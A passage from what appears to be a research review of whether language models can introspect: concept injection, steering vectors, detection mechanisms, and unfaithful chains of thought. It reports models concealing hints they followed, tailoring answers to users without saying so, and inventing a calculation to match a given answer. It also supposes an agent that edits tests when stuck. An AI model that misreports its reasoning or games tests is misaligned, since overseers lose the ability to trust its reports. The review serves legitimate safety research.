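Something like this seems to happen with simpler habits. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recreated Betley and colleagues' experiments with a very small change to each network. They could replace the training with a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations. With the vector for risky choices, every answer to their questions about risk counted as self-aware, just as after training. For insecure code, 76% or 87% of answers did, depending on how they obtained the vector, compared with 85% after training.

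A constant push in one direction can thus make a model describe itself as a risk-taker, much as the model in Lindsey's example says it is thinking about love because something is biasing it towards the word. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were also almost unrelated, and neither had much effect on the other kind of report. If the models had some general ability to inspect their own habits, one might expect the two vectors to have more in common.

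#### Stored self-knowledge and live monitoring

Someone who has been told all their life that they are impatient can truthfully say so while feeling calm, because they are reporting a lasting trait. Mindfulness as the *Satipatthana Sutta* describes it requires the separate ability to notice impatience as it arises.

The experiments on trained habits and preferences can't distinguish live monitoring from stored self-knowledge. Macbeth's preference weights never changed, and the researchers averaged ten reports for each character and compared them with weights estimated from many choices. A model that had stored the sentence "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" could do very well on this test. To test for live monitoring, researchers would have to alter a preference weight during a single decision and check whether the model's report about that decision changed.

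Stored self-knowledge could still make AI safer. A model that had picked up a tendency to manipulate users might report it to an auditor before being released. But the report would be the same for every conversation, so the model couldn't use it to identify which of its answers were manipulative. Because the report is equally likely with and without drift, Bayes' rule implies that it isn't evidence of drift.

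#### Shared structure between deciding and reporting

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network to find where accurate reports come from. They repeated the experiment on Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 models and tracked how the ability to report developed. Early in training, the largest model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its preferences and the intended ones, but its reports were poor (0.25). Later, its choices had improved only to 0.92, while its reports had risen to 0.83. The researchers can't explain why two of the smaller models learned to choose well but ended up with reports that were somewhat negatively related to their choices.

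A model can therefore act on a preference long before it can describe it. Reporting improved as the learned preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the information has to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words to use it. This fits the one-way flow of information through a transformer's layers.

The researchers also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. Identical patterns would score 1 and unrelated ones 0. The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, and the others averaged 0.08.

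This suggests that much of what drives accurate reporters' choices also drives their reports, which is evidence against the idea that they learn choosing and describing as separate habits. The scores overlapped too much to classify individual models, though, and an accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for unrelated reasons. And because the models still chose and reported in separate conversations, their reports drew on a stored preference rather than on watching themselves decide.

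### Labels taken from a model's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to test models' access to their own activations more directly by adapting neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a live measure of it.

The researchers gave a model sentences about good and bad behaviour and recorded its activations. They then chose a direction among those activations, such as the one that best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. They labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to where its activations fell along that direction. Finally, they showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one, without telling it what the labels meant.

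Llama-3.1-8B got better at this as it saw more examples, and it learned fastest when the labels followed the moral direction. It also did fairly well with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, though less well with those that accounted for less of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their internal activity, within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full space of activations.

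Singh and colleagues noticed that a model might do all this without monitoring anything. One of the sentences is "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". A person who had seen a few labelled examples would guess that the labels were about right and wrong, and could label this sentence without knowing anything about the model's activations.

In the first of two checks, they tested the moral direction by shuffling the original moral labels before using them to find a direction. This produced an arbitrary direction with no obvious meaning. The new labels still came from the model's own activations, so a model with access to those activations could in principle predict them. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

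For the principal components, simple classifiers trained only on the input predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did. Their input was the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it, so the labels could be predicted from the words even though they came from deep inside the network.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a model read text that contradicted a fact it had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome, and had to report how strongly it internally represented each answer. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", generally did at least as well as the model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered the model's internal state without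 changing the text, which is a stronger kind of test because the answer can't be inferred from the text.

These checks show that a model could have passed the original tests by reading the sentences. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), work by Tang and colleagues points to a similar risk, since a model can report one internal signal correctly by relying on another that is correlated with it. The checks don't prove that models lack access to their activations, however. The rest of the network may not use an arbitrary direction, and people can't report the firing of an arbitrary set of neurons either.

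A model can also fail to report information that its activations contain. Ji-An and colleagues found that the model did significantly worse than an ideal observer with access to its activations. Rubin and colleagues found a starker gap in a partly trained model. A simple classifier reading its activations could tell with 98.3% accuracy which of nine sentences the researchers had tampered with, while the model's own answers were no better than chance.

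### Controlling an internal state

Mindfulness is meant to change what a mind does, so a mindful model would have to influence its internal states as well as report them. Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can influence them by asking models to imitate one of the two labels. When a model wrote a new sentence for label 1, its activations usually moved in the direction of label 1. But if label 1 goes with kind behaviour, the model can do this by writing about kindness, which, as Singh and colleagues point out, only requires control over what it writes.

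In another version, Ji-An and colleagues supplied the sentence themselves, so the model couldn't choose its words. Aoki and colleagues object that the labelled examples still reveal the target. A model that has seen them may prepare to write something kind, and its activations may reflect this preparation even though the researchers supply the sentence.

Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which the model plays a game without being told how the scoring works. It repeats one fixed sentence 50 times and receives a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. The score depends on the model's activations, for example on how positive they are. A person reading the conversation would see only the repeated sentence and the scores. In a second version of the game the scoring is reversed, and in a third the scores are random.

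Four Llama and Qwen models played the game with three kinds of sentence. The researchers measured the results at five depths in each network, using both the activations and the model's own description of the sentence, which made 120 comparisons. In 45 of them, the difference between normal and reversed scoring was statistically significant in the expected direction. All the effects were small and concentrated in one model and in the sentences scored for positivity. In the example the researchers plot, positivity rose over the 50 turns under normal, reversed and random scoring.

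Even the significant results may not show control. The scores are part of the text, and a long run of high marks might make a conversation more cheerful. If the sentence starts out slightly positive, normal scoring gives it high marks and reversed scoring gives it low ones. The model's activations could diverge between the two versions even if the model had learned nothing about the rule. This would also help explain why the effect was most common for positivity.

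Aoki and colleagues don't claim that this kind of control is impossible. Their game is much harder than noticing a harmful impulse, so a model could fail it and still have more modest abilities. But the game removes the clues that made the earlier results look strong, and without them most of the apparent control disappears.

### The state before the question

Almost all of these tests begin by asking the model a question. This limits their use for research on mindfulness, because a meditator is supposed to notice a daydream without being asked. Asking can also change what the report is about.

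*Don't Ask* (2026) examined models that rated their own emotional states with a number. When the researchers pushed a model's activations in an emotional direction, its rating changed as expected, so the number wasn't just a guess from the conversation. But asking the question changed the state, and the ratings mostly matched the activations after the question rather than before it. The model could in principle have used its stored activations to look back at the earlier state, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did.

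A similar report from GPT-4o about a manipulative impulse might be accurate at the moment of reporting but not show whether the impulse was present before the model was told to look for harmful impulses. The instruction itself could have introduced the idea.

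## Tests that alter a model's internal states and ask what it notices

Researchers can alter a model's activations without changing the text, to stop it from answering questions about itself by reading the conversation. The usual technique is concept injection, which Lindsey introduced in October 2025 as a test of introspection, using Anthropic's Claude models.

### How concept injection works

To inject the concept of bread, a researcher first needs a pattern of activations that represents it. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations in one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector that roughly captures what bread adds to the model's activations. The software then adds this vector to the activations *h* in that layer during an unrelated conversation:

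$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The injection strength, *α*, has to be moderate. A weak injection has no visible effect, while a very strong one makes the model ramble about bread or produce garbled text.

A researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model answers. Another model grades the answer. Each part of the test corresponds to one of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness.

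| Criterion | What it requires | How the test addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | The researcher knows which concept, if any, was injected |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | The same conversation runs with and without an injection |
| Internality | The model did not infer its state from its own words | The model must report a thought before it mentions the concept |
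| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state | The model must judge whether an injected thought is present |

The test is weakest on metacognitive representation, Lindsey's term for second-order representation. A bread vector can easily make a model say "bread" without any self-knowledge. It is harder to see why the vector would make a model say that it detects an injected thought, since the vector has nothing to do with injections. Some mechanism in the network has to turn the presence of the bread concept into a judgment that the concept doesn't belong there, and most of the later disputes are about what that mechanism is.

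### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. This figure is therefore closer to a maximum than a typical rate. The model produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would produce none in 100 trials about one time in twenty.

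In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, with "amphitheaters" injected in a later layer, it began to describe its state as normal, wrote the word "amphitheaters", and stopped to remark that this was odd. The second case looks a lot like a reader noticing that their mind has wandered, but Lindsey doesn't count it as a success because the model could have noticed the strange word in its own text.

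Even successful reports may be partly confabulated. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, the model described the thought as "overly intense". The experiment can confirm that the model detected and identified the injected concept, but not that such a description is accurate.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

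In all these trials, the model knew what to look for. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections. This experiment is the closest to mindfulness, because the model had no description of what to notice. It said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing".

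In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, a similar question. Both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms than they did with the standard prompt.

### Disowned words and silent thoughts

Lindsey also tested whether models use information about their internal states without being asked about injections. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". Prefilling means writing the beginning of a model's reply for it. When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called the answer an accident.

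The model could have worked out from the text alone that the prefilled word, "bread", was not its own, since it had nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text was unchanged, but the model accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word did not have this effect. Lindsey concludes that the model was comparing the word with a stored trace of what it had been about to say.

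A mindful system could use such a check to catch itself doing something it hadn't intended. But the check can be fooled, and when it was, the model made up a reason for saying "bread", much as people in the swapped-photograph experiments explained choices they had never made. The check also detects only mismatches between intention and output, so it would not flag manipulative tactics that a model was already inclined to suggest.

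In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models' activations contained a stronger trace of aquariums than when they were told not to think about them, although most models showed some trace even then. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as telling the models to do so. In Opus 4.1, the trace faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no influence on the words the model wrote.

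This is evidence that models have some control over an internal state, but Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspection. A model can follow an instruction to think about aquariums without checking whether it is doing so. A meditator has to notice a distraction before returning to the breath, and this experiment did not include that step.

Injections worked best just over halfway through the network in the prefilling test and about two-thirds of the way through in the test for injected thoughts. Lindsey therefore suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general ability to observe themselves.

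### How a network detects an injection

Claude never encountered concept injection in training, so it is puzzling that the model can detect it at all. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B. They broke that model's activity down into features, which are patterns that researchers can isolate and often interpret.

By default, the model answers no when asked if it detects an injected thought. A group of features in the later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, promotes this answer and is most active when nothing is injected. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features respond to different kinds of disturbance. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite. Others ordinarily respond to interjections and sudden transitions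 in informal writing. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to say yes.

To test this account, Macar and colleagues left the injection in place but reset the gates to their normal levels. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then set the gates to the levels they would have during an injection, without injecting anything, and the model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Even a working monitor can therefore be wrong about the state it is supposed to track, because it responds to its own inputs.

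Macar and colleagues also have a good argument against the idea that some concept vectors merely push the model towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector should have pushed the model towards "no". In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected the injection both ways.

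The ability to distinguish injections from ordinary trials appeared during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported injected thoughts in about 40% of trials, whether or not a thought had been injected. To find out which stage of post-training produced the ability, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. Training the model to imitate good answers didn't produce it, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, did. The ability required the contrast between good and bad answers but not any particular subject matter.

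Post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate at which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The standard test can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can detect. But removing this direction would be an awkward way to build a safer system, because it also helps the model refuse harmful requests.

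### Signals that never reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found another sign that models have information that doesn't show up in their answers. In their test of stored activations in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% with the basic prompt. They then used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate layer's activations into word predictions as if the network ended there. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers.

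Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, saw similar late suppression in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where these models denied detecting anything, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

Some of this information reached the answer when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the prompt explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with false alarms at only 0.8%. A mindfulness instruction might conceivably help in the same way, by making a model more likely to report something it already represents.

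The other results make it hard to derive a general method from this. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, worse than guessing. Qwen did best, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. It did about as well when they falsely said they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done.

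Injections also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to some questions unrelated to introspection. They raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but barely changed answers to easy factual questions. The largest effect on the introspective question was 39.1 points, and part of it may have come from injections shifting uncertain answers in general.

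### Detecting something without knowing what it is

A monitor is more useful if it can identify a problem as well as detect it. Lederman and Mahowald tested whether models can do this by injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of answers in any layer.

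The models' wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where it named a specific wrong concept, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, then fill in a likely word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

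Three more experiments support this interpretation:

- **A visible hint.** The researchers made the model say the injected word, such as "Bread", before the question. This improved naming more than detection.
- **An earlier stop.** They ended the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but in the middle and later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Its correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer.

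If Qwen had identified the concept when it detected the injection, correct answers should have come at least as quickly as wrong ones. The delay in correct answers suggests that the injection gradually pushed the model's writing towards the concept. Macar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma is consistent with this, since detecting the injection and naming the concept relied on mostly separate mechanisms in different layers.

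Once a model has started to claim that it detects a concept, it needs very little self-knowledge to name it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested two models that use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. When the models were given the beginning of the answer, up to "The thought is about the word", their top prediction for the next word was the injected concept in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for the other. This is the same shortcut as in Lindsey's "love" example.

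Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. After the injection had stopped, they asked Qwen to choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. A perfect match between injected and chosen concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and random choices would give none. With the best prompt, the predictions in a late layer gave 1.66 bits. Those predictions identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

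The network evidently still held information about the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects that the model doesn't recognise as its own state, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions are a further reason for caution. During injections, they asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one setting, it said yes to the first question 29% of the time and to the second 16.3%. In many layers, it was also as likely to say that *another* model had been injected as that it had been. It reported its own injections more often than any of these in only some layers. According to Hahami, Sinha and Jain's *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the yes-or-no test may measure little more than a bias toward answering yes in small models.

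### Unusual prompts and unusual states

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests privileged access, since the text contains no clue to the injection. But they object that the test can't distinguish "someone altered my activations" from "something here is unusual", because in the standard experiment both are true in the same trials.

Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both detected real injections at a fair rate, often reported these trials as injections too. The researchers then let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

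This is a serious problem for the claim that models recognise an intervention on their activations, but less of a problem for the claim that they monitor themselves at all. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system that monitors itself could represent a state correctly without knowing what caused it. Someone who notices that they are angry has introspected, even if they don't know whether an email or a lack of sleep made them angry. An instruction to be obsessed with bread may well put a model in an unusual state. If so, a model that reports an injected thought is wrong only about the cause.

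Macar and colleagues' controls don't settle this dispute. They show that detection isn't just a bias towards answering "yes", but they don't show that the mechanism responds only to altered activations. Some of their evidence carriers ordinarily respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text. The mechanism may be adapted from a general system for handling surprises, which would explain why strange prompts trigger it and how the model can detect injections it wasn't trained on.

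*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) used a more precise test. The researchers showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. On average, Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B chose the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, respectively, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. They wrongly chose a position in 11%, 37% and 12% of trials without an injection.

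The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. A group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it named. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads their values from an injection at one position and gave the router heads their values from an injection at a second position. The models mostly named the second position.

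One of the researchers' controls is relevant to the objection about unusual prompts. They replaced the candidate words with the concept words themselves and injected nothing, and the models rarely identified those positions. So just including a word doesn't have the same effect as injecting its vector. But a word in a list is much less disruptive than an instruction to be obsessed with it, and the researchers didn't test such an instruction.

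Zou and colleagues also count detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own text, and isn't just a direct effect of the change on its wording. This is a reasonable use of the term, but it is weaker than Singh and colleagues' definition, since their crude threshold alarm could meet similar conditions.

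In November 2026, Rubin and colleagues reported that the location of an injection is easy to find. Their classifier picked the altered sentence out of nine 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, even in an untrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 network with random weights. An untrained network has essentially no self-knowledge, so a strong disturbance must leave traces simply because of how transformers pass information along.

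Without post-training, the fully pretrained version of the same network could itself name the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the injection was at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time when it was at layer 6. A high score at one layer is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can inspect the rest of its processing. The layer 0 result doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues, who studied whether a model can tell that an injection happened at all.

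### Injected pain

A safety monitor has to catch internal states that lead to harmful behaviour, and Ferrara (2026) tested one of these in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. The direction is named after the descriptions of pain, and the name doesn't imply that the models feel anything.

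The pain direction had a large effect on behaviour. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction active, compared with 29% with a sadness direction.

Ferrara tested self-report by adding the direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asking them whether anything had changed. The models were offered five answers, including pain and "nothing". Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost never named it more often than in a control condition where they could only read their own altered answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara's earlier study of eight open models, also found that the models reported changes to their activations no better than chance.

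The information was available when the models answered. A simple classifier reading their activations at that point could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Ferrara also kept the direction active during the question and answer. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

At a higher injection strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself. In the same condition, Ferrara also asked it to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, and it called the passage painful 38.3% of the time. The injection was making the model more likely to mention pain whatever it was writing about, so the 37.8% does not count as a success.

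A model without the injection identified pain more often than the injected models did, which is the opposite of what privileged access would produce. When it read the answers written at this strength, it recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. In the most extreme case, it recognised pain in 79% of the answers, while the injected model named pain in 2.2% of its reports.

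A trained reluctance to mention feelings doesn't seem to explain the missing reports. Ferrara tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop denying feelings. Under one prompt, it reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, including those with no injection, and it never named pain. Removing refusals helped Gemma detect injected concepts, but this training only made Qwen more talkative.

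These are fairly small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Ferrara also found some traces of self-report for fear and sadness, so pain may be unusually hard to report. Still, this kind of failure matters most for the proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues, because the state made the model more destructive and asking the model about it would have falsely reassured a user.

### Injected thoughts and ordinary reasoning

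Concept injection experiments weaken the claim that language models have no introspective access at all. At least when asked, some models can report an internal change that no reader of the conversation could detect. Mindful monitoring is a different task, because it would require models to track their ordinary reasoning while they work.

A model can probably detect an injected concept because it is foreign to the conversation. A harmful habit acquired in training would be part of the model's normal processing. If a coding agent had learned to edit tests whenever it got stuck, a mechanism that detects anomalies wouldn't flag the inclination to do so. Most human biases are also part of normal processing, and the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right, for example, weren't in an unusual state.

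False alarms would also matter much more in ordinary use. In the standard experiment, half of the trials contain an injection. Suppose harmful subgoals occurred in only 2% of a model's steps, and that the model detected them as well as it detects injections, which is a generous assumption. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flag is correct.

| Model and question | Says yes with an injection | Says yes without one | Chance that a flag is correct |
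|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, told about injections | 20% | 0 of 100 trials (at most about 3%) | 12% or more |
| Gemma3-27B with refusals removed, told about injections | 63.8% | 7.3% | 15% |
| Opus 4.1, asked about "anything unusual" | 42% | 20% | 4% |

The results in the first two rows might be good enough for a monitor whose flags only trigger a second check, although Opus 4.1 would miss four subgoals out of five. The test in the third row is closest to how a mindful system would have to work, but a flag would be wrong about 24 times out of 25. Even in that test, a person asked the question. None of these experiments measured how often a model flags something unprompted in the middle of a task, or whether it then corrects what it was doing.

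A closer test would inject a goal instead of a word, partway through a long task and without warning. Researchers could count how often the model stopped and returned to its original goal, and how often it stopped when they had injected nothing. The injected goal would still be artificial. For that reason, Lindsey recommends studying how introspective behaviour works when it occurs naturally, such as when a model disavows a word that someone else inserted into its response.

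## Whether self-monitoring in a chain of thought is awareness or more text

In the injection experiments, models mostly commented on their own states because someone had asked, but reasoning models comment on themselves unprompted. Their chains of thought can run to thousands of words and include remarks such as "wait" and "let me check that again". Laukkonen and colleagues see a parallel with mindfulness, or with "a kind of rudimentary meta-awareness".

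When a model writes "I notice I am drifting", its processing may really have gone off course, and writing the remark may improve its answer. Either can be true without the other, and researchers have mostly tested the two in separate experiments.

### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states what actually produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a question with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar test on students, who memorized word pairs that made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent and were then asked why they had named it.

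Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. Their simple hint was a wrong answer placed in a block of metadata around the question. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it, and they often didn't mention the hint. The researchers measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

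Gemini 3 Flash was the model most easily swayed by hints, but it was only average at concealing that it had followed them. GPT-5.5 concealed this the most, though it was only moderately easy to sway.

Other tests give more favourable results. In *Lie to Me* (2026), twelve models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it had influenced. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on the grading method, though. A second method raised DeepSeek's rate to 97.6% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%.

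Mentioning a hint is also an easy standard to meet. A model can note that the user is a conservative and then argue for the conservative side without writing that it has decided to please the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, counted only chains of thought that stated an intention to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open models material that revealed a user's leanings, along with questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Every model stated this intention less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when it had a summary, and less often when the material came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message.

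Gema and colleagues then tried to make the models more open. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and user messages by at most 7 percentage points. Asking them to credit relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models. But in Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the model became less open about tailoring its answers to the user's message. An instruction to be mindful could likewise make a model less open.

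Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a reasonable-looking argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. *Would this change your answer?* also reports chains of thought that contain nothing false but omit so much that a reader couldn't predict what the model would do.

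This line of research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin, Michael and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. Models then tended to choose A for the next question and argue for it on other grounds. Only one of 426 explanations supporting such an answer mentioned the pattern.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The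 rates in *Lie to Me* are much higher, but that study used different models, hints and graders, so the difference is poor evidence of progress.

A missing acknowledgment doesn't prove that a model lacks access to its own states. The model can read the hint in the prompt but may not register that it changed the answer, like the students who remembered the word pairs and still credited the box. Or it may register the effect and not write it down. The hint experiments can't distinguish these two cases.

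### Descriptions of a calculation that didn't happen

In 2025, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

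The model probably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition by reading explanations written for people. Nothing in that training would have connected the two skills, so the model's explanation of how it adds could be wrong without being a lie.

The model gave that explanation after its answer, but the same study also found a mismatch inside a chain of thought. The researchers set a problem that depended on the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't calculate, and mentioned that their own answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 to find a cosine that would produce it, then presented that cosine as if it had calculated it. When the problem used an easy square root instead, the written steps matched what the network was doing. A reader of the two chains of thought would have had trouble telling which was invented.

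Models can also correct themselves without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews cases in which a model writes down a wrong step in a mathematics problem and still reaches the right answer, even though the written steps don't lead there. Sometimes the model may have memorised the answer. But if the network does notice and repair the mistake, this resembles Chin and Schooler's tacit monitoring, in which people adjust their voices to a noisy room without realising it. A search for phrases like "I notice" would miss such monitoring.

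### When a model has to write its reasoning down

In most of these cases, the model could have reached its answer without the text. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. A network can carry out only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results, where anyone can see them, and read them back in.

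Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that needed decoding. One of them pointed to the wrong answer through the expression (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is then 23 and D is 3:

$$(23+3)\bmod 4 = 2$$

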